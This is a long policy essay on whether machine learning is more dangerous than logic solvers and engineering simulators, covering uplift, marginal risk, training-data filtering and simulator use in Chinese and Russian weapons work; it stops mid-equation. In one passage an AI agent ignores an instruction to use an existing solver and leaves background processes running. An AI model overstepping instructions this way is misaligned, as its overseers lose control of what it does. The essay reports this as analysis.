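# Is machine learning more dangerous than solvers and simulators? Dual use and the regulation of toolmakers

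## The three kinds of tool and the argument that they should be treated alike

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Much general-purpose software is dual-use. Logic solvers check chip designs and find mistakes in programs. Engineering simulators predict whether a bridge or an engine part will hold. Machine-learning models translate text, write code and predict the shapes of proteins. All three kinds of tool can also help people make weapons.

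Lawmakers have begun to treat machine learning differently from solvers and simulators. A small number of regulatory regimes now legally require some risk-management practices for the most capable AI models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Lawmakers have not imposed comparable rules on solvers and simulators merely for being general. Whether this difference makes sense depends on whether machine learning is more dangerous than the older tools, in what way, and what its makers could do about it.

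### Solvers, simulators and learned models

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to set true/false variables so that a formula comes out true. Given "a or b, and not a", it returns a = false, b = true. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) extends this to numbers, arrays and other types of data. Suppose a user asks for whole numbers x and y such that

x + y = 10, x > 2y, y > 2.

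Since x = 10 − y, the condition x > 2y becomes 10 − y > 2y, which holds only if y is at most 3. The condition y > 2 makes y at least 3. So y = 3 and x = 7, and the solver returns that pair. If the user adds x < 7, the solver reports that no solution exists. That answer is often more valuable than a solution. For example, an engineer who describes a chip and asks for an input that makes it malfunction hopes to learn that none exists.

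Real problems contain many either-or conditions, and most modern solvers handle them by dividing the work between two parts. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes the usual design. A SAT solver treats each statement about numbers as a true/false variable and proposes a combination of values. A "theory solver" then checks whether the chosen statements can all be true at once. If they can't, the SAT solver rules out that combination and proposes another. Had the user added "x < 7 or y > 4" to the original conditions, the program would have tried x < 7, found a conflict, tried y > 4, found another, and reported that no solution exists. The program needs no knowledge of chips or of anything else in the world. The user has to supply the whole problem in a formal language, and the work and expertise this takes is the specification burden.

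A finite element simulator predicts how an object behaves by dividing it into small pieces and solving the equations of physics on them. For example, suppose an ordinary steel bar 1 m long with a cross-section of 1 cm² is fixed at one end and pulled at the other with 10 kN, about the weight of a small car. The simulator could divide the bar into two half-metre elements, each acting as a spring that needs 40 kN for every millimetre of stretch. The pull at the free end must equal 10 kN, and the pulls of the two halves must balance at the middle joint, so each half carries 10 kN and stretches by 10/40 = 0.25 mm. The middle of the bar therefore moves 0.25 mm and the free end moves 0.5 mm.

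A straight bar can be calculated by hand, but engineers use computers to apply the same procedure to car bodies and turbine blades with millions of elements. The accuracy of the result depends on the physics included in the program. At 30 kN, this bar would pass the point where common structural steel deforms permanently, but a program that contains only the spring equation would still give 1.5 mm of elastic deformation.

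A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by hand. Suppose nobody knows any physics, but somebody has hung a 2 kN load on the same bar and measured a stretch of 10 hundredths of a millimetre. The model has a single parameter, w, and predicts stretch = w × load. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1, so the model predicts 2 instead of 10, an error of 8. The training program then shifts w in the direction that shrinks the error, here by a tenth of the error times the load, which is 0.1 × 8 × 2 = 1.6. This brings w to 2.6. The next pass brings it to 3.56, and after ten passes it is 4.98, close to the true value of 5. For a 10 kN load, the model now predicts almost exactly the simulator's 0.5 mm, although it contains no equation of elasticity. For 30 kN it predicts about 1.5 mm, which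 is just as wrong as the simple simulator's prediction.

The same procedure produces a language model when it is used with billions of parameters and a great deal of text and code. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, by the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard (2024), describes the steps. The parameters, or weights, start as random numbers. The training program feeds in numbers that stand for a piece of text, computes an output, compares it with a target (usually the next word) and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target. This stage generally takes more than 99% of the computing. Developers then fine-tune the model for a purpose such as answering questions, by continuing the training on narrower examples. Completing sentences well requires knowledge of their subjects, so Howard calls the model a "general purpose computation device". Users can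 make requests in ordinary language. Other learned models, such as predictors of protein structure, work on specialised data.

An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions. Janota and Olšák used one to build an SMT solver and wrote none of the code themselves. On a standard set of problems about equality, the agent's solver solved 7,468, while two mature solvers, Z3 and cvc5, solved 7,500 and 7,494. The agent needed a good deal of human guidance, and its solver covers only one theory. Even so, the case shows that the tools are not fully separate, since a language model can write a solver, run it and use its answers.

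### The equal-treatment argument

In an early survey of the field, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". Some tasks that take intelligence are benign and others are not, and a single task can be both. A program that searches software for flaws is useful to the owner of the software and to a burglar. At this level of generality the label fits solvers and simulators just as well, so dual use alone gives no reason to put special duties on the makers of machine learning. The equal-treatment argument builds on that:

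1. Solvers, simulators and machine-learning models are all general-purpose tools.
2. All of them can help people design weapons and make discoveries, and none has harm as its purpose.
3. The maker of such a tool cannot foresee or control what people do with it.
4. The law does not regulate makers of solvers and simulators for the generality of their tools.
5. Therefore the law should not regulate makers of machine learning for generality either.

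One source of the argument is an objection to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor later vetoed. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) wrote that an AI model is general-purpose software "much like a word processor, calculator, or web browser", and that its creator, like the developer of a browser, cannot guarantee that nobody will ever use it for harm. He added that if creators of general tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them.

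Howard asked legislators to regulate high-risk applications of AI, such as those in health care or criminal justice, and not the development of models. He did not mention solvers or simulators. Including them makes the comparison harder to dismiss, because a simulator does calculations that a weapons designer needs, while a word processor gives the designer little beyond what a typewriter would.

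The argument's conclusion follows from its premises only if like cases deserve like treatment. A critic can grant every premise and answer that lawmakers have been too lenient with simulators. A more promising reply is that the tools are all general but differ in a way that matters for their makers' duties, such as how many people they help, how much they help them, or what the maker can see and refuse.

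The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that a tool only gives answers and does not act. An SMT solver prints x = 7, y = 3 and stops. A simulator prints 0.5 mm. A person takes any action that follows and bears the blame for it. Howard comes close to stating this premise for machine learning in his essay for policymakers. He writes that weights are a list of numbers and that running a model only turns one list of numbers into another, so neither is inherently dangerous. In his view, harm can occur only once somebody deploys a system whose outputs influence something. He adds that people can still use weights and models to do harm.

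This is right as an account of the mathematics, and it holds for solvers too. It is less reassuring about agents, because their outputs are commands that other software carries out, so an agent can act just by giving an answer.

### What "dangerous" can mean

People who disagree about whether machine learning is dangerous sometimes have different kinds of harm in mind. One is misuse, where someone uses a tool to do harm on purpose. Another is accident, where the tool fails or its user makes a mistake. A third is harm from the system's own actions, where software does something damaging that nobody asked it to do. Brundage and colleagues separated intentional harm from unintended harm, which they left to the field of AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts unreliable output and loss of control together under "malfunctions". These two are better kept apart in a comparison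 with solvers, because the older tools can also produce unreliable output but carry little risk of loss of control.

Accidents are familiar to anyone who works with solvers and simulators. If an engineer enters a load of 10 kN for a bar that will carry 30 kN, the simulator gives a reassuring result and the bar fails in use. During development, Janota and Olšák's agent-written solver reported that some formulas had no solution when they did. If someone had relied on such an answer to certify a chip, they would have missed a real fault. Learned models have their own failures, such as fabricating information, but solvers and simulators can also give wrong answers that look precise.

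Harm from a system's own actions is mostly a risk with agents. Janota and Olšák's agent did two things that no user had asked for, though neither caused damage. It wrote a rudimentary SAT solver although they had told it to use an existing one, and it left long-running processes going in the background until they gave it a standing instruction to set time limits. A careless human programmer might have done the same. The most extreme case is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

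### Uplift and expected harm

Assessing the risk of misuse means estimating uplift, which is how much a tool raises someone's chance of causing a given harm compared with what they could do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some other uses of the word. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) applies the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't show what any person can newly do.

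Uplift describes one person or team. To get from there to harm, one also has to know how many people try and how bad a success would be:

expected added harm = users who try × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose ten expert teams attempt an attack, and a tool raises each team's chance of success from 50% to 70%. That adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 expected successes. Suppose also that ten thousand novices attempt it, and a tool raises each novice's chance from zero to 0.1%. That adds 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 expected successes. The novices account for five times as many added successes, even though 999 in every 1,000 of them still fail. The experts' added successes would do more total damage, however, if each did more than five times the damage of a novice's.

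Much of the disagreement about machine learning can be expressed with this small calculation. Solvers and simulators plausibly resemble the experts' tool, because people need training to get much out of them. Language models may resemble the novices' tool, or both tools at once. Nobody can settle the matter with the formula, because the true inputs are unknown and the smallest probabilities are the hardest to measure. If 200 novices each had a 0.1% chance of success, a trial would yield 0.2 successes on average and most likely show none, although 10,000 attempts would produce about ten.

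A tool can also change how many people try. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, therefore use four factors in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimate each factor first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers who use it. In the invented example, suppose the better odds lead two more expert teams to try. Expected successes then rise from 10 × 0.5 = 5 to 12 × 0.7 = 8.4, so the tool adds 3.4 instead of the 2 it would add if there were still ten teams.

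*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that the AI systems of the time added risk in seven. In these estimates, attackers using AI were more likely to succeed, launched more attacks, and could take on larger or better-defended victims. AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. The estimates are rough. Nine human experts provided them for one scenario, language models standing in for experts provided them at larger scale, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that uplift is limited to novices.

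### What people could do already

The definition of uplift contains a comparison, so a tool's uplift depends on what it is compared with. If a language model recites a fact about a virus that is also on Wikipedia, a reader who could have looked it up is no more dangerous than before. The best-known treatment of this point concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for assessing marginal risk, which is how much such models add to the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Without that comparison, an analyst blames the new tool for harms that people could already cause.

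Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences that exist without them. The analyst next presents evidence of the risk that open models add, judges how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that those six studies did not, on their own, establish an increase in risk, though they did not call the studies wrong.

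They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program many generated inputs until something breaks, and defenders can run the same searches on their own systems and repair what they find. They judged the marginal risk of fake intimate images to be considerable. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but a model fine-tuned on pictures of one person lets people with no skill make them, and it can run on a laptop or a phone.

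A verdict of this kind can go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. Two years later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI, open or closed, and that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

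An experiment can include the baseline in its design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026), defines uplift as what a model adds for a non-expert over public tools alone. In a controlled test before a model's release, people with little or no scientific training drafted plans for simulated attacks. One group had only ordinary internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third began without the model and then revised its plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model's help matched an expert teacher's ratings for quality of instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains, the radiological one. Without a comparison group, the ratings for instruction alone would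 have seemed alarming in more domains.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. Another difficulty is that each freely available tool becomes part of the baseline against which analysts measure the next one. Suppose ten successive tools each raise each novice's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. Across the 10,000 hypothetical novices, each tool adds one expected success, which may look tolerable, but together the tools add ten.

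Engineers have had solvers and simulators for decades, so every baseline includes them, and their contribution to weapons work is easy to overlook. This favors the older tools. A fair comparison means asking, for each tool, what the user could do without it but with everything else that is available.

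## What makes a tool general-purpose

The equal-treatment argument starts from the claim that solvers, simulators and machine-learning models are all general-purpose tools, but "general-purpose" can mean two things. A tool has expressive generality if people can state many kinds of problem in its input language. It has practical generality if it gives useful solutions to many kinds of problem without a specialist to set them up. A tool can have expressive generality but little practical generality. A piano, for example, can produce almost any tune but is of little use to someone who can't play.

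### Timetables, circuits and programs as SAT problems

A SAT solver accepts only true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Its wide range comes from reduction, which means translating one problem into another so that a solution to the translation gives a solution to the original. Suppose a school has to fit exams A, B and C into a morning and an afternoon slot. Some students take both A and B, and others take both B and C. Let a be true if exam A is in the morning and false if it is in the afternoon, and define b and c likewise. The rule that A and B must not clash becomes

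(a or b) and (not a or not b),

which holds only if exactly one of the two exams is in the morning. The rule for B and C has the same form. The solver might return a = true, b = false, c = true, which puts A and C in the morning and B in the afternoon. If one student also takes both A and C, the school adds a rule for that pair, and the solver reports that no timetable exists.

Engineers translate circuits in much the same way. To check that a simplified circuit matches the original, they describe each gate with a few short conditions, give both circuits the same inputs and add the condition that the outputs differ. Any solution is an input for which the new circuit gives the wrong output, and if there is no solution, the two circuits always agree. To analyse code, engineers write out a fixed number of the program's steps, represent each bit of memory at each step by a variable, and check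 whether any input leads to an error.

In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed why so many problems fit this form. Finding a timetable for a thousand exams can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished timetable for clashes. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One can write the checking procedure as a circuit, and the circuit as a formula that has a solution exactly when some answer would pass the check. Every problem in NP therefore reduces to SAT. Since SAT is also in NP, computer scientists call it NP-complete.

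NP-completeness concerns what people can express and doesn't guarantee that they'll get an answer. Each new variable doubles the number of combinations, so 300 variables allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Modern solvers rule out most combinations without trying them. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey of the field, they can solve many industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables, probably by exploiting hidden structure in them, but perform poorly on certain random and cryptographic problems. OpenAI announced an algorithm in October 2026 that is faster in theory, but the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still searches exhaustively on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

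Translating a problem well also takes skill. For example, the rule that at most one of 1,000 deliveries may use a certain truck at noon becomes 499,500 separate conditions when written pair by pair. An experienced user can make the formula much shorter by adding auxiliary variables, but adding m variables to n raises the number of possible combinations from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, so this doesn't always help. The survey lists finding good translations as an open challenge in the field. Even professional programmers have trouble. *np hard does not mean easy* gives the example of package managers, which choose compatible versions of software. Off-the-shelf solvers were too slow for this job, so the makers of one leading technique, PubGrub, rebuilt the solving algorithm from scratch to add rules of thumb from their own field.

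### What simulators cover

A finite element simulator has less expressive generality than a SAT solver. It can't schedule exams, for example, because an exam timetable has no physical properties such as stiffness. But it can model much of physics, because many phenomena obey equations of the same form. In the steel bar of the earlier example, the pull in each half was proportional to the difference in movement between its two ends. The heat flowing through each half is likewise proportional to the difference in temperature between its ends. Each half-metre of steel conducts about 0.01 watts per degree of difference. If 1 watt enters at the free end, the fixed end stays at 20 °C and no heat escapes from the sides, the middle settles at 120 °C and the free end at 220 °C. The program solves the same two equations with different numbers. Engineers use related methods for vibration, magnetic fields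 and airflow.

A simulator is only useful where somebody knows the equations and has measured the materials. An engineer can look up the stiffness of ordinary steel in a table. For a new alloy, somebody first has to stretch samples in a laboratory, and the stiffness of living tissue varies from person to person. A simulator can calculate how far a chair's seat will bend, but not whether customers will find the chair comfortable, because no accepted equation predicts comfort.

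### One bracket, three tools

A single task makes it easiest to compare how much a user must specify for each of the three tools. Suppose a steel arm sticks out of a wall and carries a load of 500 N, about the weight of 50 kg, 200 mm from the wall. The arm is 40 mm wide and 15 mm thick. Its owner wants a lighter arm of the same width that holds the same load.

An engineer could do this by hand. The highest stress in such an arm is 6 × load × length / (width × thickness²). Here that is 15,000/h² newtons per square millimetre, where h is the thickness in millimetres. Common structural steel bends permanently at about 250, so an engineer who wants a safety factor of two would allow at most 125. The stress is 124 in an arm 11 mm thick and 150 in one 10 mm thick. The engineer would therefore choose 11 mm, which makes the arm about a quarter lighter.

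| Tool | What the user supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | The stress formula, the allowed stress, and every condition that a sensible bracket must meet | A thickness that meets the conditions, or a report that none does |
| Finite element simulator | A three-dimensional shape cut into a mesh, the stiffness of the steel, where the wall holds the arm, and where the load acts | The stresses and bending of that one shape |
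| Language model | A sentence, such as "Design a lighter steel bracket for a 20 cm shelf that holds 50 kg" | A proposed design, usually with reasons |

A user might give the solver the conditions 125 × h² ≥ 15,000 and h < 15, where the thickness h is a whole number, and get h = 12. Adding h < 12 gives h = 11. Adding h < 11 should then give no solution, which would prove that nothing thinner works, as long as the formula is right. But the solver may instead return h = −20, which satisfies all the conditions. The user forgot to state that thickness is positive, which a human engineer would assume without being told.

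The simulator's user doesn't need the stress formula, because the program calculates stress from the laws of elasticity. It can do this for shapes that no textbook covers, and it would show the extra stress around screw holes, which the formula ignores. However, it only assesses the shape the user gives it. Some packages can trim material automatically, but the user still has to define what they may change. Interpreting the results also takes training. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, for instance, the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer, so a beginner could mistake a meaningless number for a warning.

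The language model's user doesn't need to know the formula or the strength of steel. The training text included engineering textbooks, tables of materials and advice about shelves, so the model can fill these in, along with the fact that thickness is positive. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability to the method of training. Developers train a task-specific model on examples of one task with the right answers attached. They train a language model to fill in missing words, and it forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a test of practical generality, since a model could accept any request in English and still fail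 the test by answering badly.

The model can fill in missing details incorrectly. The sentence about the shelf leaves out where the 50 kg will sit. If the model treats the weight as evenly spread, the load acts as though it were 100 mm from the wall, and an arm 8 mm thick appears to be strong enough, with a stress of 117 MPa. If the owner then puts everything at the outer edge, the stress is 234 MPa, just below the level at which the arm would bend permanently. A solver's user could make the same mistake, but would at least have to type in a distance. A model can also get the strength of steel wrong or make arithmetic errors. Connecting it to a simulator helps with the arithmetic but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the shelf.

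A language model moves much of the work from stating the problem to checking the answer. This saves an engineer time, because checking a bracket is quicker than designing one. A novice gets an answer they could not have produced, but often can't tell whether it is right.

### Felten's fallacy

In 2002, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that no one can design a computer that does everything except the harmful things. He had heard at a conference in Washington that politicians saw the general-purpose computer as a threat to copyright and much else. In *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, he replied that a designer can build either a computer that does everything every other computer can do or a special-purpose device that does a tiny fraction of the interesting things. Felten admitted that he had no simple explanation for this, but he thought the best one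 readers sent him came from Arnold Kling, whom he quoted in *Kling*. Kling compared designing a limited-purpose computer to designing a spoken language that can express only some thoughts.

A computer needs only a few basic operations, such as adding, comparing and jumping to another instruction, to imitate any other computer. If a designer removes one operation, programmers can usually rebuild it from the rest. Removing enough operations to prevent this also stops most useful programs from working. The designer also can't add a perfect check that blocks bad programs. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property.

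Seth Finkelstein, one of Felten's critics, objected that a designer need only make bad uses very difficult, not impossible. Felten answered in *More on the Almost-General-Purpose Language* that some programmer would then write a library that makes the difficult thing easy. He also softened his own claim, saying that restrictions are possible but cause "huge collateral damage". His point about libraries also applies to specification burden. Solvers and simulators are hard to use, which gives some protection against misuse, but a language model that can write their input files weakens that protection in many fields at once.

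Felten's argument applies fully to SAT solvers. The formula for the three exams could also describe three radio stations that share two frequencies. A solver designed to refuse one problem would have to refuse the other, because both have the same formula.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, extend the argument to generative AI. They warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". For example, an image generator trained without any unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw a recognisable Mickey if its training data included people's own photographs with the character in them. They also point out that harmless outputs can serve harmful ends, depending on what the user already knows and intends, and no change to the model can control that.

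But a model's abilities depend on its training data, so its maker, unlike the designer of a computer, can limit particular abilities by leaving out data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training text of small language models, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model could have matched that model's grasp of medical text with a seven-thousandth of the computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text on dual-use biology and found that their models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training. Such models are broad tools that lack knowledge of one subject, contrary to Felten's claim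 that there is "no in-between".

However, filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject, not just its ability to help someone misuse it. A model that knows no medicine can't help a doctor any more than it can help a poisoner, which is the collateral damage Felten had in mind. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the request. Felten's argument therefore shows that makers cannot build harmlessness into a model and keep all of its benefits. It doesn't prove that they can do nothing, since they can filter what a model learns, and those who run models on their own servers can also refuse requests and monitor use.

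### A narrow model and a spreadsheet

Some machine-learning models are narrow. A protein-structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict its folded shape. It can't plan a timetable or design a bracket, and in both senses it is less general than a language model. Narrow biological models can still be dual-use. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left certain viral data out of the training sets as a safeguard. The developers evidently did not think the models' narrowness was enough protection.

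A spreadsheet is the opposite case. The owner of the bracket could type possible thicknesses into one column and the stress formula into the next, and see that 11 mm is the first to pass. People use spreadsheets for budgets, timetables and physics, and modern versions of Excel can in principle express any computation. This generality doesn't make spreadsheets especially dangerous, because the user has to supply nearly all the knowledge.

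Practical generality matters more, because it affects how many people can use a tool and for how many purposes. It can raise expected harm by increasing both the number of users who attempt harm and their chance of success. But it doesn't measure danger, since a model that helps millions of people with brackets and letters but fails at the difficult steps of a harmful project may add less risk than a narrow program that does one of those steps well. On regulation, Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the many uses of a general model carry different risks, and that what they share tends to be technical properties such as size and computing, which are often poor proxies for harm.

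Generality has more bearing on how hard a tool is to control. In 2020 the United States began to require export licences for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in aerial and satellite images. Aitel noted in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that the same code might work on medical scans or game graphics and so fall outside the rule. He argued that the more widely useful a technology is, the less a control on any single use achieves.

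The first premise of the equal-treatment argument is therefore true of expressive generality, at least for solvers and language models, but not of practical generality, where language models are far ahead. Whether this makes language models more dangerous depends on how far their lead extends to the difficult parts of harmful work, where a plausible but wrong answer is little use and a novice cannot easily recognise one.

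## Simulation software in weapons programmes

The second premise of the equal-treatment argument is that solvers, simulators and machine-learning models can all help people design weapons. The evidence is strongest for simulators. A leading car-crash program descends from code written at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and weapons designers in China and Russia use commercial simulators from the United States. How much the software helps them is harder to establish, and depends on what else they have.

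### From a nuclear bomb to car crashes

In the mid-1970s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, was working on a bomb for release from low altitude. The designers wanted to calculate what hitting the ground at about 40 metres per second would do to it. David Benson recalls in *The History of LS-DYNA* that two-dimensional programs were inadequate and that no three-dimensional software for impacts was available. In 1976 John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer at the laboratory who had taken one programming class, wrote a three-dimensional program of about 5,000 lines called DYNA3D.

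DYNA3D is a finite element simulator, but an impact is harder to simulate than a steady pull on a steel bar because the forces keep changing. The program therefore advances in very short time steps. At each step it calculates the force on every joint of the mesh, divides it by the joint's mass to get the acceleration, and updates the joint's speed and position. Each step must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the errors grow out of control. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so it crosses a 5 mm element in a millionth of a second. At that step length, a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes about 100,000 steps.

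The procedure is the same for a bomb and a car, because the same equations describe the steel in both and a car can also reach the bomb's impact speed of 144 km/h. The United States cancelled the bomb, but the program, DYNA3D, spread. In 1978, after a request from France for the source code, the laboratory released it into the public domain without restrictions. Companies later asked for permission to sell their own versions. They didn't need it, but a laboratory lawyer always granted it by letter. By 1988 the laboratory had sent out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and related programs.

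Benson, who became the second developer in 1984, added a way to detect when a crumpling surface folds onto itself, which crash simulations need. The first model of a whole car, in 1986, had 3,439 elements. In 1989 Hallquist left to found a company that sells a successor, LS-DYNA. By 2005, LS-DYNA users were simulating cars with 1.5 million elements. LLNL's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* mentions other uses of the code, including the design of beer cans and the study of bird strikes on jet engines.

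Another part of the premise is that none of the tools has harm as its purpose. DYNA3D began as part of a weapons project, but the harmful purpose belonged to the project, not the equations. Restricting the program because of its origin would have restricted software that now makes cars safer. However, a regulator who judged LS-DYNA by its customers in the car industry might forget that it can still do the weapons work for which Hallquist wrote the original program.

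### American software in Chinese missile research

In October 2022, The Washington Post published an investigation of Chinese groups that work on missiles, including hypersonic ones, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Its reporters searched Chinese procurement databases and other contract documents, and interviewed six scientists in Chinese military laboratories and universities. They found that dozens of organisations involved in missile work had bought American technology in more than 300 sales since 2019. Almost 50 American firms made the products, which included measuring instruments as well as software. At least 50 of the buyers were on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence.

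Much of the software simulates flight. Aeroelasticity programs, for example, calculate how air bends a structure and how the bending then changes the airflow. An American researcher told the Post that engineers usually design the missile in software, fly it in simulation until it completes its mission, and only then test it in a wind tunnel. The Chinese scientists said that commercial American programs saved them time and money on wind tunnels and launches. One said their laboratory couldn't do some things without foreign technology.

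Contract documents can prove that a buyer acquired software but not how the buyer used it. The Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics bought programs made by two American companies, Zona Technology and Metacomp Technologies, through resellers. According to two Chinese military scientists, the academy was instrumental in designing the hypersonic vehicle that China sent around the Earth in 2021. The Post could not determine whether the software played any part in that design. *US software fuels China's military research, despite Washington ban*, an earlier article in the South China Morning Post, provides more direct evidence of use. It describes a paper in which a team at China's National University of Defence Technology reported using software from Ansys, a large American vendor, for most of its aerodynamic simulations of a hypersonic missile.

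The vendors denied knowingly supplying these groups. Zona's chief executive said he knew of no direct sale to the academy, though Zona had sold software to Hifar, a Beijing company that resold it. Zona's distributor said he had warned Hifar not to sell to restricted groups but hadn't checked, "because they promised me and I trust them". Hifar's website listed more than 50 military groups and suppliers as partners. Metacomp's lawyer said the firm did not know whether or how the Chinese groups had obtained its software. Ansys said it had no records of the sales, including those to the National University of Defence Technology, and raised piracy as a possible explanation. Siemens, whose software reached two universities on the Entity List, declined to discuss specific customers but said it monitored them and regularly stopped sales to restricted ones.

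Ansys may well have been right about its records, since a reseller or a pirate can supply a program without its maker's knowledge. One Chinese scientist told the Post that research institutes also share software freely with each other. In *Addressing Gaps in US Export Controls Related to China* (2022), Ian Stewart partly blamed rules that encourage companies not to find out who the final user is.

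The US government responded mainly by restricting buyers and resellers. In June 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, added several of the resellers in the Post's investigation to the Entity List. Its reasons for that round included hypersonic flight modelling and the use of Western software to manage weapons. BIS added seven more Chinese organisations in January 2025. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), in the Federal Register, lists the use of proprietary software to model weapons design among the reasons. In March 2025 BIS added another 80 organisations from several countries, partly to impede China's hypersonic weapons programme.

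### Russian air defence and the missing substitute

A foreign simulator adds little if a country has an equally good one of its own. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), by researchers at the British defence institute and partner organisations, suggests that Russia doesn't yet have one. The researchers examined job advertisements, university courses and articles by Russian weapons engineers, and found that Russian makers of radar components remained critically reliant on foreign software, particularly for modelling and simulation. One radar factory, for instance, had advertised for engineers with experience of an Ansys program that models microwave parts. In October 2024 a Russian body responsible for replacing foreign software counted 65 types of product without a domestic substitute, 52 of them modelling and simulation tools for electronics.

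An institute of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, has spent about a decade developing LOGOS, a simulation package meant to replace several Ansys products. The RUSI researchers found almost no evidence that important air-defence companies had adopted it, and Russian engineers have written that it still lags behind foreign software. Job advertisements are indirect evidence, since a factory may ask for skills in its old software while it switches to new software. Even so, foreign programs have remained in use after years of sanctions, which suggests that they give Russian designers a real advantage over the alternatives.

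China may depend less on foreign tools than it did in 2022. In August 2025 the Computer Network Information Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported an analysis of 210 simulations of scramjets, engines that burn fuel in a supersonic stream of air. Each simulation had more than 18 million cells, and the team used a domestic supercomputing platform. As such capacity grows, access to American products helps China less, even if simulation matters as much as before.

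### What a simulation can replace

Car makers have published more about the savings from simulation than missile designers have. According to 1999 figures cited by Benson, engineers crashed 150 prototypes during the five-year development of the Ford Mondeo, at an average cost of $250,000 each. By a conservative estimate, simulation could replace 30% of them, which would save 45 cars and about $11 million but leave 105 to crash. Simulations have improved since then, but the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* notes that the final tests behind safety ratings still require real cars.

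Simulation also lets a team try more designs between tests. The Mondeo's engineers crashed a car about every 12 days. Several years later, a large crash simulation took 12 to 24 hours, so a team could have tried at least a dozen variations in those 12 days and built only the best. Using more processors shortens the wait further. In one trial of LS-DYNA, a model with about a million elements took nearly five and a half hours to run on 128 processors and 32 minutes on 2,048.

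Speed can't supply missing facts about materials, however. Suppose a block of foam behind a bumper pushes back with a force of

a × d + b × d² kilonewtons

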